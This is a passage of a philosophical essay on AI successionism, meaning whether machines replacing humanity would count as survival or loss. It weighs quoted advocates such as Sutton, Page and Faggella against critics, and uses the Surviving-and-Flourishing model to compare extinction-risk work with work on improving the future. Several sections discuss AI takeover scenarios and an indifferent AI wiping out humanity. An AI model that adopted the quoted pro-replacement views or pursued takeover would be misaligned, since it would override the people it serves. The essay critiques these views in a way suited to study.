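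A reader named Jari asked whether the 2026 estimate allowed for mirror life created before advanced AI, and pointed out that new technologies could make the world much easier to destroy over the next 75 years. The question about mirror life is a good one because both of MacAskill's reasons could fail at once. If mirror bacteria killed humans and many other animals before AI was self-sufficient, no machines could carry on without us, and there would be fewer species that might replace us.

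Ord's one-in-thirty estimate for engineered pandemics suggests how large the risk from biology might be. If every catastrophe it covers killed all humans before AI became self-sufficient, and intelligent life had a 50 per cent chance of evolving again, the risk of total extinction from this cause would be about 1.7 per cent. The risk should be lower than that, because some of those catastrophes would leave survivors and some might happen after AI became self-sufficient. A figure below 1 per cent is therefore reasonable, but it assumes that intelligent life is likely to evolve again and that machines are durable.

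### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that causes other than AI have a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity this century, after which intelligence has an even chance of evolving again. Suppose also that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, and that the machines persist in nine out of ten of those cases. In the tenth, the machines also fail and nothing evolves to replace them, perhaps because their industry has ruined the biosphere. Treating the two causes as mutually exclusive gives these results.

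| Cause | Human extinction | Intelligent life continues or returns | Total extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes other than AI | 1% | 0.5%, as another species | 0.5% |
| AI | 5% | 4.5%, as machines | 0.5% |
| Both | 6% | 5% | 1% |

Human extinction is six times as likely as total extinction. If Mogensen's doubts are justified and the chance of re-evolution is only 10 per cent, the probability of total extinction rises to 1.4 per cent. If the machines persist in only half of the AI cases, because they depend on fragile factories or destroy one another, it rises to 3 per cent. If half of the disasters unrelated to AI happen after machines become self-sufficient, and the machines always survive them, it falls to 0.75 per cent.

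The calculation changes much more if the persisting machines have nothing of value. Adding the 4.5 per cent chance that machines persist without us to the 1 per cent chance of total extinction gives a 5.5 per cent chance of losing everything of value, assuming that a newly evolved species would be worth as much as ours. AI accounts for half of the risk of total extinction in the example, but ten-elevenths of the risk of losing everything of value.

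## Would machine successors count as survival, and should people accept them?

In the example above, the 4.5 per cent of futures that contain machines but no humans could count as survival or as loss, depending on what was worth preserving about humanity. Some people have suggested that a successor could preserve it by being conscious, having good values or descending from particular humans. Others think that only the survival of the human species itself counts. A hard case for all of these views is a conscious AI that has its own aims and is indifferent to whether humans live.

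### Consciousness

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a society with great wealth and advanced technology in which nobody is conscious. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". Anyone who thinks a future is good only if someone enjoys it would see no value in this society, however large it grew.

A universe filled with unconscious machines could even be worse than an empty one. MacAskill and Trammell point out that another species or aliens might build a civilisation if ours disappeared. If there is an even chance of that, and their civilisation would be worth as much as ours, total extinction would halve the expected value of the future. Unconscious machines that spread everywhere and left no room for anyone else would reduce it to zero.

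Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. A computer could be conscious if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, but not if it depends on living tissue, however intelligently the computer behaved. The 2024 essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that an AI whose goals differ from ours need not be less conscious than one that shares them, and that many people undervalue such systems because they picture something that only makes paperclips. Even if these systems were only 70 per cent likely to be conscious, they might be more conscious than humans or care more about creating welfare. If machines could support ten times as many lives as humans could, and the lives were just as good, a 70 per cent chance of consciousness would still give them seven times the expected value.

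A conscious life can still be a bad one, however. Pain guides animals away from harm, and an AI might give its worker machines something similar if this made them more efficient. If the AI didn't mind suffering, it would have no reason to look for a kinder design. A takeover by the conscious but indifferent AI would not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition, which is in terms of intelligent, sentient life. But the future it made could be terrible if it cared as little about its own workers as about us.

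### Good values

Paul Christiano sees two reasons it could be good for AI systems to spread through the universe and achieve their goals. They might be doing what humans want, or their own success might be valuable in itself. He spends most of his time on the first possibility but considers the second a plausible plan B.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to be worth more than 90. He guessed at the time that the value of unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would make up for about 25 per cent of what people lose by failing to align it, but said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90. If unaligned AI would otherwise be worth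 nothing, the average unaligned AI would be worth 25 by his guess, far below the threshold, though some systems might reach it.

Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter much more than its experiences, because its preferences determine what it builds. He expects that an AI trying to make as many of some object as possible would probably produce little of value compared with what could have been achieved, even if the objects happened to be conscious and enjoyed their lives, because nobody would be trying to produce value.

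To show what a good successor might look like, Christiano imagines simulating the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation, then handing it control of the real world shortly before it reaches our stage of development. He does not think this is a realistic way to build AI. The simulated people would not be obliged to obey us, but he finds the golden rule compelling, and we might hope that a civilisation in our position would do the same for us. The rule works only if people choose their successor carefully, because handing control to a civilisation that would pass it on to just anyone is no better than picking a successor at random. We would have to predict how strangers would behave once they were powerful, which might be as hard as aligning an AI.

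One objection is that if people are glad to hand over the world to an AI, its values must already be close to theirs, so it is aligned. Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for a system that is trying to do what its operators want. A successor could have good aims that are not ours, just as people can value a stranger's friendships without wanting those friends for themselves.

Much of what looks like a change of values is a change of method. A cave-dweller might at first pity us for having no caves, before seeing that houses provide better shelter. Similarly, descendants who found strange new ways to love or to learn would still be pursuing something we recognise, unlike a machine that pursued only paperclips. This weakens the argument that we should worry less about alien values because our own descendants a million years from now may also want things that we would find absurd.

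The AI that is conscious but indifferent to humans might still care about its own kind, explore, or make things of great beauty, so its indifference doesn't settle whether people should accept it as a successor. But if it killed eight billion people because they were in the way, it would badly violate the golden rule, and this would be evidence of how it would treat any weaker minds it created later.

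### Descent from particular humans

An upload would begin with one person's memories, attachments and habits, so its values would at first be about as good as that person's. That makes it safer than a newly built mind with unknown values, unless the person was a tyrant. Philosophers disagree about whether the upload would *be* that person. A scanner could produce two uploads from the same brain, and they could not both be the original person. But what matters may still survive if somebody remembers the same life, loves the same people and carries on the same work.

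The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) classes uploads as a new species rather than as humans because they would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly. That fits the definition of terminal extinction, but it doesn't show that uploading would destroy what people care about. Someone who wants to see their grandchildren grow up might gladly do so as an upload.

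In a passage quoted in *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), the economist Robin Hanson argues that future AIs will be "literally our descendants" and that natural selection favours instincts for helping even very strange descendants. AI systems do inherit a great deal from people, because they learn from human writing. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports meeting a researcher from a major AI company who was cheerful about extinction because he thought the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human text.

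Hanson's appeal to evolution is weak. AI systems inherit no genes, so any genes that led people to give way to machines would disappear along with those people. And even if natural selection did favour something, that would not make it right.

An AI that wiped out humanity could still be a descendant in this loose sense. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that such a system might be a "super-successor", because humans created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and then had descendants, some good and some bad. On this view, the conscious but indifferent AI carries on something of humanity. But a mind can learn from everything humans ever wrote and still have almost any values, so descent through training data is a poor reason to let it replace us.

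### The human species

Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, so their deaths cannot be all that makes extinction so terrible. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be that, without extinction, other people will outlive them. Whether machines could take the place of those survivors depends on why their survival matters, which is less obvious.

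Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two explanations of why humanity's survival matters. The first is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. Happy machines would serve this purpose as well as happy humans, and there could be far more of them. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo explains Frick's idea by comparing humanity with natural wonders, cultures and great works of art. Someone who values a painting in this way wants to preserve it, and would not be satisfied if a gallery burned it and hung a better one in its place.

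On the second explanation, an indifferent AI that replaced humanity would destroy something of value, however happy the AI was. Other things could still outweigh that loss. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick leaves open what humanity's survival consists in, so it is also unclear what would count as preserving it. Machines might continue a culture, though they could never continue a biological species.

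Many people reject the first explanation because they think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. This view, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, seems to imply that no number of happy machines could make up for the deaths of everyone alive. But the philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality can be "greedy", meaning that a harm combined with a neutral addition may not make the world worse overall. Suppose that killing everyone is bad and creating trillions of happy machines is neutral, in the sense that we cannot rank the world with them against the world without them. Then we may also be unable to rank a world where machines have replaced everyone against a world where people live on, so anyone who relies on neutrality to condemn replacement needs to answer Broome's objection.

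The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He expects that many of their projects would then seem pointless. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one specific sense, than our own, because humanity's imminent disappearance would do more to undermine our ability to treat other things as mattering than our own deaths would.

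Machines could fill part of this gap. A novelist might take comfort in knowing that conscious machines would read her books, and a mathematician in knowing that they would build on his theorems. A cancer researcher would have less to hope for, since machines don't get cancer. The indifferent AI would offer very little comfort, because it would have no interest in continuing anything people had started. Dying knowing that it would inherit the Earth might feel much like dying knowing that the Earth would be destroyed.

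Handfield, another philosopher, argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial, meaning they come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these to reverse eventually and favour hastening humanity's end. One cause might be machines that could live better than humans on the same resources. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between partial reasons to prolong the species and impartial reasons to end it. Partial reasons seem a plausible account of why many people want humans in particular to continue. They don't have to believe that humans are the best possible beings, just as parents don't have to believe that their child is the best in the world.

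### The case for succession

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* (2026), a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with the name, but the idea is decades old. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (2024) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines "the children of our minds". In *Robot* (1999), he described them as humanity's best hope for a long future and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

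Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who received the Turing Award in 2025, also compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Earlier, Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quoted him saying that humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

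Others see replacement as part of a cosmic process. The Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and in 2015 he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

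Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has developed the position at greatest length. He wants people to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and have experiences and kinds of moral value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He said people could ask cosmic questions instead of tying "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

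Faggella calls what the successor should carry forward "potentia". The No Set Gauge essay objects that every simple definition of ultimate value becomes absurd at the extreme. For example, the best possible universe may be random noise if complexity is what matters, or a thin cloud of gas if entropy is. The essay remarks that Faggella gets around this problem by inventing his own word. It argues that "intelligence" escapes such results only because nobody can define it mathematically, and the same seems true of potentia. A reader replied that they understood potentia to mean life becoming more complex in ways that respect individuals. They took Faggella to be questioning whether humans must stay in charge, without presupposing that AIs would take over. This version is more attractive, but it is much less clear that it requires anyone to replace us.

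### Predicting, approving and permitting

Advocates of succession often move between predicting it, approving of it and claiming that it is permissible to bring it about. In a 2023 talk, Sutton called the succession from humans to AI inevitable and said that people should prepare for it and not fear it. But predicting succession gives no reason to approve of it. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but that doesn't make it good to kill them. If replacement were inevitable, there would be no need to persuade anybody to allow it. At most, the prediction could show that we should try to make the successor a good one.

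The prediction is also open to doubt. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), the commentator David Shapiro expects machines to surpass us in nearly every ability but doubts that they will replace us. He argues that people want to survive and that nobody will invest in a product meant to replace humanity. The argument about investors proves little, since Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies could gradually weaken humanity's position while each was only trying to win customers. Shapiro considers this possibility but isn't convinced. He thinks people might use advanced technology to perfect the human body instead of leaving it behind.

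A future can also be better without anyone having the right to impose it. A city might be more beautiful if a park replaced a street of houses, but that does not entitle a developer to demolish the houses while people are living in them. Faggella's torch argument is about which future is best. To establish a right to bring that future about, he would need to show why the people whose world it is may not refuse.

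Handing over power is also a different choice from handing over existence. The No Set Gauge essay separates *control* successionism, the view that human judgement should no longer steer the future, from *experiential* successionism, the view that a universe where only machines have experiences could be as good as ours or better. Someone could accept one and reject the other. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes people in San Francisco who want humanity to live on but would let a benevolent superintelligence decide its future. The blogger Scott Alexander, for instance, has written that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world. An irreversible handover would be disempowerment, even if people had chosen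 it.

### Objections and replies

The most direct objection to succession is that nobody has asked the people it would replace. Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that there are about 8.3 billion people and that about 8.3 billion of them do not want digital beings to take over. Samuel likewise writes that the average person would probably find successionist answers repugnant. Neither cites a survey. Torres's rounding could also hide a sizeable minority. If one person in a thousand favoured replacement, there would be 8.3 million supporters and still about 8.3 billion other people, but those supporters could not consent on behalf of everyone else.

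Some people think the public would change its mind if it understood how good a digital future could be. Torres attributes a view like this to Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, and considers it highly dubious. Even if the view is right, it is a reason to wait until people have changed their minds, and does not justify acting sooner.

Sutton's comparison with children suggests a better reply. Parents don't ask the world's permission to have children who will one day run it. But children normally take over as their parents grow old, without killing them. We also stop grown-up children who try to kill people, even though we would never want a button to turn them off. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime.

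Succession would be easier to defend if it were voluntary. One reader of the No Set Gauge essay imagines someone in the future who finds an AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they would rather leave it as their descendant than have children. If everybody freely made that choice, the species would end without anyone being killed or overruled. Frick could still regret the loss of something valuable, but nobody's rights would have been violated. But the choice would have to be genuine. The essay points out that someone given enough fentanyl would keep choosing it, and this would not show that the drug was good for them.

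A violent replacement would kill people with plans and families, who have more at stake than the number of happy lives in the universe. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* finds the value of technical alignment work very uncertain and perhaps neutral from a total utilitarian perspective, which counts everyone's welfare equally, including that of possible future beings. It finds the work much more clearly good if we give special weight to preserving the species or to the people alive now. Most people do think the living have a special claim, since they would not allow someone to kill one person to create two happier ones.

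AI systems might have moral claims of their own. If they were conscious, humans who insisted on staying in control could cause suffering on an enormous scale, for instance by forcing billions of digital minds to work. That would be a strong reason to give AI systems legal protection, and perhaps some say in how the world is run. It would not be a reason to hand everything over to them, because ending the mistreatment of one group does not require another group to disappear.

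Even someone who would happily be replaced by conscious machines has a reason to wait if they are unsure whether the machines would be conscious. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that they would be, and that a future full of conscious beings, human or machine, is worth 100, while a future without any is worth 0. Handing over the world now has an expected value of 70. If people waited until they knew, and then handed over only to conscious machines, the future would be worth 100 provided humanity survived the wait. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of surviving it is more than 70 per cent.

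At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years, so it could accept a very long wait. At 20 per cent a century, it could accept a wait of one century but not two. By the reasoning that Greenblatt applied to sparing humans, a thousand-year delay would itself put only about one five-millionth of the reachable universe out of reach. The argument is weakest where it assumes that waiting would settle whether machines are conscious. Research might never settle that, but nobody could undo a handover to machines that were not conscious.

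People may also fail to notice what they are giving up. The No Set Gauge essay imagines a "forest successionist" who offers to replace a wood with plastic trees that outdo real ones in every quality a visitor can name. The visitor can always think of something else, such as the insects or the sound of the leaves, because no list captures everything that is good about a forest. The essay argues that the same is true of love, happiness and meaning. A reader objected that a plastic forest is obviously worse, but that a better forest is easy to imagine, with bigger trees, more species and no ticks. The reader added that loggers have already cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwood forests on the American West Coast, so the forests we know are hardly untouched. The objection is fair, but it shows only that improvement is possible, and destroying the original before anyone knows what made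 it good is still risky.

Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a cosmic ranking of value obliges us to step aside. It would not show that conscious machines matter less than we do, since their lives would be valuable to them. The No Set Gauge essay similarly appeals to what it calls territoriality, the idea that people may defend their place in the universe without first proving that they are the best possible use of it. A reader replied that AI systems, or the founders of AI companies, could claim the same right. The principle therefore works better as a right of self-defence, which lets people resist replacement but doesn't let anyone seize the whole universe.

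In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit suggests that successionism appeals to people because it relieves the tension between working on AI and believing that it could be disastrous. People more often relieve this tension by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, but some decide that humanity's replacement would be no tragedy. This explanation may well be true of some advocates, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so their arguments need to be addressed separately.

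Accepting machine successors is much easier to justify if humanity is already dying out. Lavazza and Vilaça hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if a slow disaster such as a series of incurable epidemics were about to end the species, they would build humanoid robots that learned our best characteristics by imitating us. They want these heirs to be at least conscious or rational. Since rationality alone would be enough, this standard allows what Bostrom describes, an advanced society with no conscious beings in it. They suggest that even unconscious heirs could pass on human knowledge to visiting aliens, but that seems a small consolation. Conscious heirs with decent values would be far better than nothing, and people could reasonably prepare to create them as insurance without committing themselves to welcoming human extinction.

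### Who counts as a successionist?

Samuel's May 2026 article described AI successionists as people who consider AI our rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had attended Faggella's symposium, and she concluded that the view was becoming highly influential. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and some guests hoped to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them.

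On 5 October, Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the operating system. The psychologist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to be describing a successor species. The post was surprising partly because Musk had opposed Page's view in 2015. Musk didn't say that humans should die out, and a computer keeps its bootloader after starting up. But in the post he judged humanity's success by what machines achieve, and he gave no sign that human survival is part of the goal.

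Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already used the metaphor in 2017, when he wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge with machines. He wanted to avoid the first outcome. The writer Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, uses the metaphor with approval in her essay "The Silicon Man", where she suggests that humans evolved "to mine the silicon".

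The day after Musk's post, Torres attacked Samuel and Häggström's framing of the subject in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026). Torres argues that the label covers only people who want newly built AI to displace us, and so hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to replace our species but want to become those posthumans themselves, for example as uploads. Torres sees the two groups as rival kinds of "pro-extinctionist". In the article, Torres names Altman, Amodei and Yudkowsky as members of the larger group, and in a comment on Häggström's newsletter, Torres extended the charge to Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill.

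Torres admits that people could want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres considers it totally implausible, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. The same dispute arises over whether AIs that took over would let humans live, and Torres's argument has the same gap as the argument that they wouldn't. If keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the available resources, posthumans who cared about us even slightly could spare that much. Uploads of people who had human friends and relatives seem more likely to care about us than a newly built AI.

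Those whom Torres accuses generally deny wanting humanity to end. Torres's earlier Truthdig article, *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, acknowledged that many of them would vehemently reject the label "pro-extinctionist" and say that they care deeply about avoiding human extinction. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Ćirković, who defends transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology, writes that most transhumanists do not consider the extinction of present-day humans necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He points out that new forms of life often leave older ones in place. Bacteria, for instance, still thrive more than two billion years after more complex cells evolved. This example offers limited reassurance, because bacteria do not compete with us for most of what we want. The other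 hominin species, which competed much more closely with our ancestors, are all extinct.

Torres is right that a promise to prevent "human extinction" can mean very little if the speaker counts uploads as human. But accepting that the species might change or end is different from wanting to end it, and Torres often treats an expected result as a goal. For example, the case against Amodei relies on his statement that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, but argues that it would die out anyway.

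The evidence about Yudkowsky is stronger. According to The Nation, he has described a happy future in which people become digital beings, who might then "clear all the humans off the earth" and leave it as a park. The article also reports that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligent beings. Yet he is also among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence with present methods, because he expects the result to be worthless as well as deadly. It is more useful to ask whether someone's preferred future would let people who refused to change go on living and having children on Earth than to apply either label. The park Yudkowsky described would not allow this unless everyone had agreed to leave.

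## If some form of survival is likely, what should people work on?

People who want to help the far future can try to ensure survival or try to make the future better. If intelligent life from Earth will probably continue in some form, that may favor improving the future, but the choice also depends on how much good each kind of work could do, how likely that good is to last, and which outcomes count as survival.

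### The Surviving and Flourishing model

In Forethought's 2025 paper on better futures, MacAskill and Trammell reduce the comparison to two numbers. S, for Surviving, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to make the future almost worthless. F, for Flourishing, is how good the future would be on average if no such thing happened, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then roughly

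S × F.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example close to his own views, in which the chance of survival (S) is 80 per cent and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The future's overall expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

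The ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F),

which is greater than one whenever S is greater than F. The first four rows of the table use MacAskill and Trammell's inputs, and the last is an added example.

| S | F | Gain if survival were certain | Gain if every surviving future were the best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
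| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and settle on about 100. They expect F to be low because they think the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to aim for. A society with none of today's worst problems and plenty of everything people now want might still achieve only a tiny share of what is possible. Someone who thinks such a society would have most of what matters might put F at 90 per cent, as in the last row, and would then consider survival the bigger problem.

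F also depends on how good one thinks the best future could be. MacAskill and Trammell set the ceiling at the 99.99th percentile, a future so good that there is only a one-in-10,000 chance of a better one. If someone starts with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, then comes to see a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future ten times better than the old ceiling, their expectations for the future improve only slightly. But F falls to about 1.1 per cent, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 360. This does not mean the future has become easier to improve, because the ratio compares the value of solving each problem completely, which nobody expects to do.

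### Worlds that need rescuing

Preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened is evidence that the world was badly run, and a badly run world is less likely to have a good future. MacAskill and Trammell give an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, F is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent, while in the badly run one, F is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent, as before.

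Now suppose that someone prevents a catastrophe. It was 19 times as likely to threaten a badly run world as a well-run one, so there is a 95 per cent chance that this world is badly run. The expected value of the future they have saved is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%,

about a fifth of what the average suggested. Removing all the risk would then gain only 0.38 points instead of 2.

The example assumes very large differences between the two kinds of world. If F were 12 per cent in one and 8 per cent in the other, with risks of 15 and 25 per cent, a rescued future would still be worth 9.5 per cent. The danger might also come from something that has little to do with how well people run the world, such as the difficulty of aligning AI. MacAskill and Trammell give one reason rescued worlds might even be better than average. If AI software could become far more efficient than people expect,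 AI systems would become dangerous sooner, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computing power. They find this less convincing than the argument that rescued worlds are worse than average, but accept that this is debatable.

### Survival in later centuries

A civilisation that survives this century could still die out in the next. The full model therefore has a third factor, L, the chance of surviving for something like a billion years after 2100, which makes the value of the future roughly S × L × F. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing people do now affects L, so L multiplies the value of every option equally and they can leave it out.

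That assumption fits badly with their own example. If being well run makes a world both better and safer this century, it would probably make the world safer in later centuries too. Suppose L is 50 per cent and better institutions would raise it to 60 per cent. The value of the future would rise by a fifth, as much as if F had risen from 10 to 12 per cent, but the model would leave out this gain.

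Leaving out L also works only if very long survival is reasonably likely. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a century, the chance of lasting a billion years is practically zero, and nearly all the expected value lies in shorter futures that the model ignores. The model therefore suits people who expect the risk to fall sharply, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts.

### How an AI takeover counts

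A 20 per cent chance of not surviving is consistent with MacAskill's later estimate of a less than 1 per cent chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, because S can fail while intelligent life continues. MacAskill and Trammell count a future as not surviving if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 per cent. A machine civilisation could therefore fill the galaxy and still count as not surviving.

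Suppose, for illustration, that total extinction accounts for 1 of the 20 percentage points and AI takeovers with worthless results account for the other 19. If the futures saved by prevention were as good as the rest, preventing all total extinction would gain 0.1 points of value and preventing all the takeovers would gain 1.9. Nearly all the benefit of "survival" work would then come from changing who or what controls the future.

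MacAskill and Trammell chose this definition because a takeover by misaligned AI is unlikely to have a value of exactly zero. If only zero counted as not surviving, almost all current work on the long-term future would arguably count as work on flourishing. But with their cut-off, the ratio can change greatly when the value of the future barely changes. If each machine civilisation in the example is worth 0.05 per cent of the best feasible future, S is 80 per cent and the ratio is about 36. If each is worth 0.2 per cent, the takeovers count as survival, so S rises to 99 per cent, F falls to about 8.1 per cent and the ratio rises to about 1,100. Preventing a takeover then counts as improving F instead of S, so people can't use the ratio to decide whether to work on it.

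Aliens cause a similar problem because the model measures the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. If worthless machines from Earth displaced a thriving alien civilisation, their value would be far below zero. That would put them outside the range the model treats as not surviving, so they would absurdly count as a kind of survival. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by measuring value relative to such a takeover, since they don't want to win the argument by relabelling work to prevent AI takeover.

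Aliens could also make F lower than it seems. Suppose our expected future is worth 10 and the best is worth 100, but in either case we would displace aliens whose civilisation would have been worth 2.5. The difference we make is 7.5 in the expected case and 97.5 in the best, so F is 7.7 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

### The 2025 debate week

The effective altruism movement's online forum debated the same choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants voted on whether extra effort does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by improving the futures in which we survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). They were meant to consider where the next talented person or funder would achieve the most.

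The word "our" caused most of the difficulty in the debate. *Announcing*, Tremlett's introduction to the debate, defined it as all Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the future's expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish. Under this definition, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives.

Users voted by placing their picture on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Best of*, the forum's weekly review, shows an image of the scale with the final vote. The result is hard to interpret because people with similar priorities could vote on opposite sides. In Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but voted against the statement. Like MacAskill, he thought preventing an AI catastrophe would mostly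 improve the future without preventing extinction as the debate defined it. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning, so he ignored the definition and voted in favour.

When Tremlett suggested counting a world of unconscious machines as extinction, Cotton-Barratt objected that people might never agree on which machines were valuable, and asked what would happen if only a small part of an AI system had any value. He preferred to use four aims that MacAskill had distinguished:

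- giving Earth-originating intelligent life a future at all;
- making human-controlled futures better;
- making AI-controlled futures better;
- making human-controlled futures more likely.

The four aims are more useful kept separate. Someone who thinks AI will probably take over no matter what people do might work on giving it better values, which does little for the other three aims. Cotton-Barratt suggested contrasting the first and last aims with the middle two, which would put preventing an AI takeover on the same side as preventing extinction, as most people would expect.

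Much existing work serves several of these aims. One commenter on Tremlett's introduction compared such work to avoiding a serious car crash, which might kill you or leave you alive but much worse off. The forum user jackva argued that few projects clearly serve only one side of the question, and that publicly weighing extinction against other goals could alienate potential allies. Another contributor to the EA Forum discussion thought that mixed-purpose projects had more leverage than those that only improved the future.

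Some voters doubted that the future would be good. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, but if it were −5 per cent, removing a 20 per cent risk to survival would lower the future's expected value by 1 percentage point. John Salter thought the far future would be bad on average on our current course, and Charlie Harrison worried that people might treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. When Greg Colbourn asked why someone with Salter's view wouldn't try to cause extinction, Salter replied that it would be hard without breaking good rules such as not lying or killing. A better conclusion from his view is that people should try to prevent the suffering that makes the future look bad.

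### Will improvements last?

In her May 2026 post, Michelle Hutchinson asked why people concerned with the very long run had become less focused on extinction. She wrote that a decade earlier they had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, but that they now worried much more often about dangers such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power.

Hutchinson found three changes in the world that could justify the shift. AI models had turned out to understand human goals fairly well, which made alignment look more promising. AI was advancing at a moderate pace, slow enough for a few people to plan how to control superintelligence but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. And the American government seemed less willing to regulate AI or respect the separation of powers than people had expected. But the shift might also have causes that don't justify it, such as the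 drama over OpenAI's board, or the appeal of concerns about power concentration to allies who find extinction far-fetched.

Her main worry was that most effects of our actions disappear, often within years and almost always over millennia. Extinction seems different because it is permanent. Suppose an improvement to society has a 10 per cent chance each century of being undone, while a civilisation that avoids extinction has a 0.1 per cent chance each century of ending. The improvement would last ten centuries on average, and the civilisation would last a thousand. This hundredfold difference would outweigh MacAskill's ratio of 36.

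But Hutchinson also recognized that preventing extinction might not have permanent effects, since humanity might die out a few decades later anyway. Other kinds of effects could last if advanced AI lets someone fix a society's values or government in place for a very long time. She remained uncertain, but was inclined to give dangers other than extinction somewhat more priority than before.

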